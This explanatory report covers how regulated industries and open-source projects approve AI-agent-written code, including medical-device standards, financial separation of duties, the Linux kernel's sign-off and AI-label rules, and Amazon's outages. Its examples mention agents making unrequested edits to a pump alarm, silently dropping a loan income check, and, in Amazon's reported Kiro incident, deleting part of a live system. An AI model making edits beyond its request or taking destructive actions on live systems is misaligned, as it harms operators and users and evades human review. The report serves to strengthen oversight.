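IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, classifies each piece of software by the worst harm it could contribute to, after accounting for safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Worst harm | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk of harm | Written requirements, tests of the complete software, a list of known faults |
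| B | An injury that is not serious | The above, plus a documented architecture, checks on each unit of code and tests of the units together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The above, plus a detailed design for each unit, which somebody verifies |

The pump's blockage software would probably be in class C, because a sudden dose of some drugs can kill. If the pump had a separate mechanical valve that reliably prevented such a dose, the class might be lower.

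When a manufacturer chooses the software's safety class, it has to assume that the software will fail, however unlikely that is. It therefore can't move the pump's software from class C to class B because of an agent's record, no matter how good that record is. This rule prevents the mistake that Rogers, the Canadian telecoms company, made when it let earlier successes lower the risk rating of its next change.

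Each part of a program inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents why that part can have a lower one. If the pump maker wanted to put the screen software in class A, it would have to show that this software can't interfere with the alarm through the processor they share. An agent's edit could later undo that protection without changing the alarm's code.

The standard also requires somebody to approve a change request before a developer alters the software. The team then analyses whether the change could create a hazard or weaken an existing safeguard, makes the change, verifies it, and keeps a record that links the request to the result. The pump agent's edit to the battery alarm would fail at the first step because nobody had requested it.

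If an agent adds an outside library, the library counts as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for software that nobody developed for the device or that lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer must identify the exact version. In classes B and C, it must also state what it needs the library to do and check the supplier's published list of faults. The agent's own code is a poor fit for this category, even though nobody at the manufacturer wrote it, because the manufacturer commissioned it for this device and can create the missing records.

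### Who approves device software

IEC 62304 leaves the choice of approver largely to the manufacturer's quality system and does not require the reviewer to be independent of the developer, even in class C. For electrical equipment such as pumps, a related standard, IEC 60601-1, requires the person in charge of validation to be independent of the design team.

Since February 2026, US quality-system rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device makers. A company must review, verify, and approve design changes, and validate them where appropriate, before putting them into effect. Staff whose work affects quality must be competent, and the company must keep records of their training and experience.

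The old US rule required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The switch to ISO 13485 removed that explicit safeguard. The new standard calls for representatives of the functions concerned and any other specialists. A pump maker should keep the old requirement in its own procedures, because otherwise the developer who prompted an agent may be the only person at the review who knows what it was asked to do. The FDA's 2002 software guidance supports keeping it, since it describes validating one's own work as extremely difficult and recommends an independent evaluation where possible, especially when the risk is high.

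Device regulators do not appear to have issued a rule specifically on code written by AI agents. The FDA's guidance on AI in devices mainly covers AI that runs inside the product, such as software that looks for tumours in a scan. Hubmayr mentions an earlier FDA warning letter, from February 2025, about AI-based devices sold without the right authorisation. A manufacturer should therefore assume that agent-written code must meet every requirement of its safety class, and that "the agent didn't tell us" would be as weak an excuse with a medical device as it was with a drug.

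### Finance: keeping the author away from the release

Financial companies control software changes partly to prevent fraud. A programmer who can both write a payment program and release it could add a line that sends money to their own account. Companies therefore have different people write, approve and release each change, a practice called *separation of duties*.

Several laws lead companies to this arrangement. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Act does not specify who must review code, but auditors usually test how a company changes the software behind its accounts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Detailed rules under that Act explicitly require the people who approve a change to be independent of those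 who request and implement it. The payment card industry's rule against authors reviewing their own code has a similar purpose.

Agents can defeat this separation while the records still look correct. Suppose a developer at the bank has one agent write a change, a second approve it and a third release it. The log shows three accounts, but one person directed all three and could have used them to steal. The bank should count the people who control the accounts, and an agent that writes code should not have the credentials to release it.

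*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight whenever a financial institution uses AI for strategic functions. These include approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. The policy also calls for controls on data quality, model evaluation, explainability and AI-specific cyber threats.

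Kang extends this to agents that write the code for such functions, reasoning that the institution is responsible for its software whoever wrote it. That is his interpretation, and he stresses that his paper is not compliance advice. On a narrower reading, the policy covers an AI system that decides who gets a loan but not an ordinary formula that an agent wrote.

A bank has good reason to review an agent-written formula heavily, even if the narrower reading of the policy does not require it. If a language model assessed each application, a loan officer would have to be involved and might notice a strange decision. With an agent-written formula, the program may process thousands of applications without anyone looking at them, so the person who approved the formula would be the last one to exercise any judgement.

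### What auditors accept as evidence of understanding

Auditors of financial reporting have long had to decide whether a reviewer really reviewed something. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ranks the ways to test a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, applied to a change in the bank's minimum credit score, they are:

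| Test | What the auditor would do |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the approver how they checked the change |
| Observation | Watch the approver review a similar change |
| Inspection | Read the approver's notes, test results and questions |
| Reperformance | Repeat the check on the same version and compare the result |

Under the PCAOB's standards, auditors need more evidence than answers to their questions. In 2013 guidance on managers' reviews of financial figures, PCAOB staff added that a sign-off provides little or no evidence that the review worked. The staff wanted auditors to look at what the reviewer expected to see, which differences the reviewer investigated and how the reviewer resolved them. The guidance predates coding agents and does not concern code, but its point about sign-offs applies well to clicking a button to approve an agent's code.

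Suppose the approver of the credit score change estimated from last year's applications that the new minimum would admit about 300 more borrowers a month, but a trial run admitted 900. If the notes show that the approver noticed the difference, found that the agent had also dropped an income check, and sent the change back, an auditor has good evidence that the approver understood the change. A note reading "tested, looks fine" would give the auditor nothing to follow up.

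None of these tests measures understanding directly. Someone could copy a convincing estimate from an agent, and an auditor who repeats a calculation can confirm the result but not who produced it. Auditors also examine samples and concentrate on controls that affect the accounts, so they may never look at a change to the mobile app.

### How one mortgage lender organised the work

*Building an Agentic SDLC in a Regulated Enterprise*, published by the US mortgage lender CMG, describes the company's pilot of building software with agents. The pilot began in September 2025 with a small, invited group of senior staff and grew over four phases. Holland, who wrote the account, is CMG's head of technology and is describing his own programme, so he has reason to present it well.

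Work passes through six stages: intake, requirements, design, development, user acceptance testing and release. A product owner describes what the business needs, and the agent asks questions when the description is vague. An engineer must accept the request before development starts. People approve the architecture, review any design work the change needs, and sign off the acceptance tests. In between, agents write the code, check it and prepare the documents.

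On one new project, the median time from accepting a request to having a pull request ready fell from 55 hours to 1.3 hours over two weeks. Holland credits clearer requirements, not a faster AI model. The measurement leaves out the time people then spend reviewing and testing, and the requests may also have become smaller or simpler. The drop is therefore no evidence that CMG can safely release software forty times faster, though it is good evidence that waiting for requirements had been slow.

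CMG's records are better than those of many software teams. Holland explains in *What Enterprise Agentic Coding Actually Requires* that each branch name includes the number of the request behind it. The pull request includes a report on how the agent checked each acceptance criterion and the result. CMG marks a request as released only when the software goes into use, so the records distinguish finished work from released work.

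But a branch name links every edit on the branch to one request, even if the request didn't call for that edit, so it can't replace matching each edit to a requirement.

Holland suggests that when an auditor asks how the company knows it tested a feature, the company can answer with a link to the machine-generated report. That is a reasonable answer, but it would not show whether the person who approved the feature understood it, because an agent wrote the report. The command that produces the report also reviews the code and creates the pull request. Human reviewers then take over, but Holland does not list reading the code among the human gates.

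CMG also has a lighter route for maintenance, infrastructure and cleanup of old code. Engineers can create these tasks themselves, and the tasks skip the product owner and count as accepted immediately. This saves time on work that customers never see. However, CMG assigns the route by the kind of work, not by what happens if the change fails, so a task that touches loan decisions or payments should go back to the stricter route.

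Holland says that any engineer in the programme can run any of the agents' workflows. Someone could falsely claim to have approval, but the infrastructure team would check before providing anything, and the attempt would leave a detailed trail. Separation of duties is meant to prevent the act, and a trail only helps investigators afterwards, so much depends on whether the people at each gate really check.

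Holland admits that most of CMG's code is older and harder to measure, that its methods for testing AI-written code are still developing, and that the company can't yet easily tell when a request spread over several codebases is complete. He wrote after five months of use, and neither post gives a defect rate.

### Which failures each regime recognises

An approval can fail because nobody signed, because the signer was not qualified, or because a qualified person signed without really reviewing.

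| Regime | Nobody approved | The approver was not qualified | The approver did not really review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rules | A violation, since the quality unit must approve procedures and specifications | A violation, since staff must be fit for their assigned jobs | A violation, as the FDA's demand for an actual review at Purolea makes clear |
| EU drug guidelines (Annex 11) | A change outside the required procedure | A breach of the guideline on qualified staff | Harder to show; the draft Annex 22 would have companies monitor some reviewers |
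| Medical devices (IEC 62304, ISO 13485) | An unapproved design change | A gap in competence or its records | A failed verification, though the paperwork may look complete |
| US audits of financial reporting | The control did not operate | The control failed, even with a signature | The control failed, and the signature is little evidence otherwise |
| Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy | A strategic function without human involvement | The requirement, as Kang reports it, sets no test of competence | It sets no test of the quality of the review either |

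A missing approval is the easiest failure to find, because a program can search for it. Checking qualifications takes longer, since somebody has to compare the signer's experience with the change. An inspector or auditor usually has to question the reviewer or repeat some of the work to find out that a change was approved without a real review, and few have time to do that for more than a sample.

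The consequences also differ. If auditors find a serious enough weakness in how a listed US company controls its software, the company has to disclose it, even if its accounts are correct. US drug law goes further. The FDA treated Purolea's drugs as legally "adulterated" partly because the company's manufacturing controls did not meet the rules. Under that provision, the agency does not have to show that any particular bottle was contaminated. Skipping a review can therefore make a drug unlawful to sell even if the drug itself is unaffected.

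## Practice in operating systems and cloud services

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most cloud servers and every Android phone. Its maintainers, the developers responsible for each part of the kernel, decide which changes to accept, and no regulator has to approve their decisions. Cloud companies also approve most of their own changes, but they run the software themselves, so they can release a change gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

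### What a kernel sign-off certifies

A developer who sends a change to the kernel, called a patch, adds a line reading "Signed-off-by" with their name and email address. By adding it they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The project introduced the DCO in 2004, after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Under the text in the Linux kernel documentation, contributors certify one of three things:

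- they created the patch "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence
- it builds on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it
- they are passing on, unaltered, a patch that someone else certified

None of these concerns whether the code works, so a developer could truthfully sign off a patch that causes crashes. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own sign-offs, and it may end up with three or four. These record the route the patch took but don't indicate how many people tested it.

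The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). An agent cannot hold a right to submit code or answer for a false statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The duty to review comes from this policy, not from the DCO, so someone who submits an agent's patch unread breaks the project's rules, but their sign-off may still be true.

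The DCO also fits poorly when an agent wrote the entire patch from a one-sentence request, since it is debatable whether the person created it even "in part". LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the kernel's licence could become unenforceable in the United States if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote, because purely AI-generated work gets no copyright there. This seems overstated for a project with three decades of human-written code, but the doubt about new code is reasonable.

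Another kernel line, "Reviewed-by", is much closer to an attestation. Someone who adds it states that they did a technical review, are satisfied with the submitter's answers, and know of no problem that should keep the patch out. They expressly do not guarantee that the code will work.

| Line | Who adds it | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | The submitter, and each maintainer who passes the patch on | That they had the right to submit it or pass it on | Whether the code works |
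| Reviewed-by | Someone who reviewed the patch | That they found no reason to keep it out | Which checks they made |
| Assisted-by (until October 2026) | The submitter | That an AI or other advanced tool helped | Which parts the tool wrote, and whether anyone checked them |

### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

The "Assisted-by" line originally named the agent and the model version. Its stated purpose was to track AI's role in kernel development. In July 2026, Corbet proposed replacing both names with "LLM" in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, and the Linux kernel documentation used the shorter form by September. A spring patch, *[PATCH] docs*, warned that omitting the line might impede a contribution's acceptance.

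Most Linux kernel contributors seem to have left out the label disclosing AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%, carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If AI helped with only half of the changes, about 7,400 of the 16,649 unlabelled changes, or 44%, would also have had AI help, and a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing label.

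Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Few maintainers asked about AI use. At a summit in Prague on 8 October, about 30 kernel developers agreed to drop the label, and the documentation no longer includes it.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that careless work would be harder to weed out without some other form of disclosure. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the project should expect contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. He sarcastically suggested that Pinchart prove his understanding by no longer using compilers.

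Torvalds has the better test for accepting a patch, because a label does not show whether the submitter understands the code. But disclosure helps reviewers decide where to look. The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, which remain in place, explain that reviewers' time is scarce and that it helps to know which parts a tool wrote. The summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The mailing list's archive keeps those letters, but the code's history often does not, so someone investigating a fault years later may have to search the archive for them.

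The kernel's documentation also contains instructions for agents that look for bugs. An agent must try to write a program that triggers the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. It must also state what it could not build or test, and it must never send anything itself. The instructions recommend writing the fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning. That may well produce better fixes, but any misunderstanding also carries over into the fix and its test. The person who signs off should therefore confirm that the bug is real before judging the fix.

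### Projects that ban AI code or require an explanation

Some projects avoid the problem by refusing AI-written code. The Russian-language article *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that the operating system NetBSD has banned such code since 2024, and that the computer maker System76 has banned AI content in COSMIC, its desktop software. NetBSD's rule treats AI-written code as having a doubtful licence unless the project's leaders approve it in writing, so it addresses the same licensing risk as the DCO.

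Developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have debated a resolution that would require contributors to label AI-assisted work, "fully understand" it, and vouch for its technical merit, security, licence compliance and usefulness. This would go well beyond the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), because vouching for technical merit is a claim about the code itself.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help. But it forbids them to list an AI tool as a co-author or add an "assisted-by" line, according to a summary quoted in a Linux kernel mailing list thread on simplifying that label. Reviewers therefore learn about the tool, but only people are listed as authors.

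A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce because, like a label, it relies on contributors to be honest about using AI, and few kernel contributors used the label. If the rule instead requires contributors to be able to explain their code, a maintainer can check by asking questions. A contributor could paste those questions into an agent and send back its answers, so a conversation is better evidence than written comments. However, few volunteer maintainers have time to talk with every contributor.

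### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carries the opening of that article, quotes an internal briefing note whose "contributing factors" included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that there had been four severe incidents in a single week. Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that customers could not buy anything or see prices during one outage of almost six hours, which Amazon officially blamed on a faulty software update.

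The Financial Times also reported the rule on senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied to Fortune that it had such a rule or that AI had written the faulty code. It said only one incident involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki.

These accounts contradict each other on the sign-off rule, but less clearly on the incidents. The note referred to "Gen-AI assisted changes", which could include a change an engineer typed after getting bad advice from an agent. Amazon denied the narrower claim that AI had written the faulty code. The two sides still disagree about how many incidents involved AI. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon quickly deleted the reference to AI from its documents, which could mean that the reference was embarrassing or that it was wrong. Amazon doesn't appear to have published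 a full account of the incidents, and no outside investigation seems to have settled the matter.

To catch the mistake in the wiki incident, a reviewer had to know that the page was out of date, and seniority is a poor substitute for that knowledge. A junior engineer who worked on the service every day might have known, while a senior engineer from another team might have found the advice sensible. A rule that applied only to AI-written code would also not have covered the change if the engineer wrote it personally. It would be better to require approval from someone who currently maintains the affected service, though that person could also be relying on the old page.

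Senior engineers tend to have seen more failures and can more easily refuse a colleague's change, but their time is limited. If 12 engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a week and a careful check takes half an hour, review takes 30 hours a week, or 10 hours for each of three senior engineers. If one leaves, the other two need 15 hours each. This is a practical concern at Amazon, which has laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*.

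### What a US government supplier signed

A signature can also cover how a whole company works. From 2024, US federal agencies collected a security attestation form from the makers of much of the software they used. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed that the company:

- developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as restricted access and monitoring
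- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
- kept provenance records for that code and those components, as far as feasible
- checked for security vulnerabilities before each release and had a process for dealing with them

Knowingly making a false statement could be a crime. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew the government-wide requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for the form, so a supplier has to check its contracts.

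The form described a company's process and didn't require the chief executive to know about each change to the software. Suppose a company sells payroll software to an agency, and its chief executive truthfully signs the form in March. In April, a change written by an AI agent makes the software overpay 2,000 employees. Every statement on the form could still be true, because a company can have secure servers and scan for vulnerabilities and still sell software that miscalculates pay.

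A statement about one change has the opposite weakness. A reviewer can correctly attest that the payroll calculation is right, but if intruders control the build server, the agency may receive a different program from the one the reviewer checked. The reviewer usually can't see that risk, but the company can control it. A customer therefore needs statements from both the reviewer and the company, and neither signer should let the customer mistake one for the other.

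### Releasing a change in stages

Operators of large services assume that some faults will get past every reviewer. In a staged release, they first send a change to a small share of servers or customers and compare the results with those of the old version. If errors rise above a set limit, the system restores the old version automatically. Otherwise, the operators send the change to a larger share.

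On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start properly and download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages but sent this kind of file to everyone at once, much as Cloudflare did with its settings a year later. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages too.

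A small first stage limits the damage from a fault, but it can be too small to reveal it. Suppose a cloud service handles 100 million requests an hour, and one in 10,000 normally fails. An agent's change makes one more request in every 100,000 fail.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Normal failures in an hour | Typical chance variation | Extra failures from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | About 10 | 10 |
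| 10% | 1,000 | About 32 | 100 |

At 1%, the extra failures look like ordinary variation, but at 10% they are about three times the usual variation, so the system would probably detect them. An attester who relies on a clean first stage should ask how large a fault that stage could have detected.

Automatic rollback also responds only to what the operator measures. It can catch a crash, which produces an error, but miss a wrong price like the one Moonwell's oracle returned, because the response looks normal. Before the release, someone should work out which measurement would change if the agent had misunderstood the request. For a billing change, that might be the average bill.

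Restoring the old program may not restore the old data. Suppose an agent replaces a database column of full names with separate columns for first and last names. If the same release deletes the original column, the old program can't run after a rollback because the data it needs is gone. A safer plan takes several releases:

1. Add the new columns and fill them, while the program keeps using the old one.
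2. Have the program write to both the old and new columns.
3. Have it read from the new columns, while still writing to both.
4. Stop using the old column, and delete it once the new version has run without problems for some time.

The plan lets the operator undo everything before the deletion, so early mistakes are easier to fix. The whole task still needs heavy review because nobody can reverse the final deletion without a backup.

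The kernel's developers have less control than a cloud operator. They publish weekly test versions before each release, which gives volunteers and companies a chance to find faults, but they cannot withdraw a release from computers whose owners have installed it.

### A second person for access to live systems

Some of the most dangerous actions never appear in a pull request, such as when an engineer or agent with access to a live system deletes a database with one command. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and recreated part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions and said the outage affected one service in parts of mainland China. It later required a second person to review access to live systems.

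Overly broad permissions and an agent's bad decision can both contribute to an outage like this, and a second approver can guard against either. The approval should cover the exact command and the system it will run on, and it should expire soon afterwards. An approver who is told only that an agent needs access "to fix the environment" can't know that the fix involves deleting it.

When a service fails at night, waiting for a colleague's approval may do more harm than acting alone. Many operators therefore allow emergency access without prior approval, but alert other staff at once and review every command afterwards. An agent should not have this access, since a person can use it after reading the agent's proposal.

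### When these safeguards justify lighter review

Staged release supports lighter review if the fault would show up quickly, the first stage could do little harm, and the operator has tested the rollback. A cloud company could apply this to its own changes as follows:

| Change | What a small first release would reveal | Can the operator undo the harm? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new layout for the usage page | Errors or complaints within hours | Yes | Light |
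| A faster way to resize images | Slow or broken images | Yes, if it keeps the originals | Light |
| A new billing formula | Possibly nothing, since wrong bills look normal | Partly, through refunds | Heavy |
| Wider access to customers' files | Nothing, since the access works | No, once someone has copied a file | Heavy |
| Deletion of old backups | Nothing until someone needs one | No | Heavy |

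For the last three, a successful first stage could make an attester more confident without providing much evidence. Suppose the company deletes 1% of its old backups and nobody complains for a week, because nobody needed them. The attester would learn more by checking which backups customers' contracts require the company to keep, and by having someone restore one of the remaining copies before the company deletes more.
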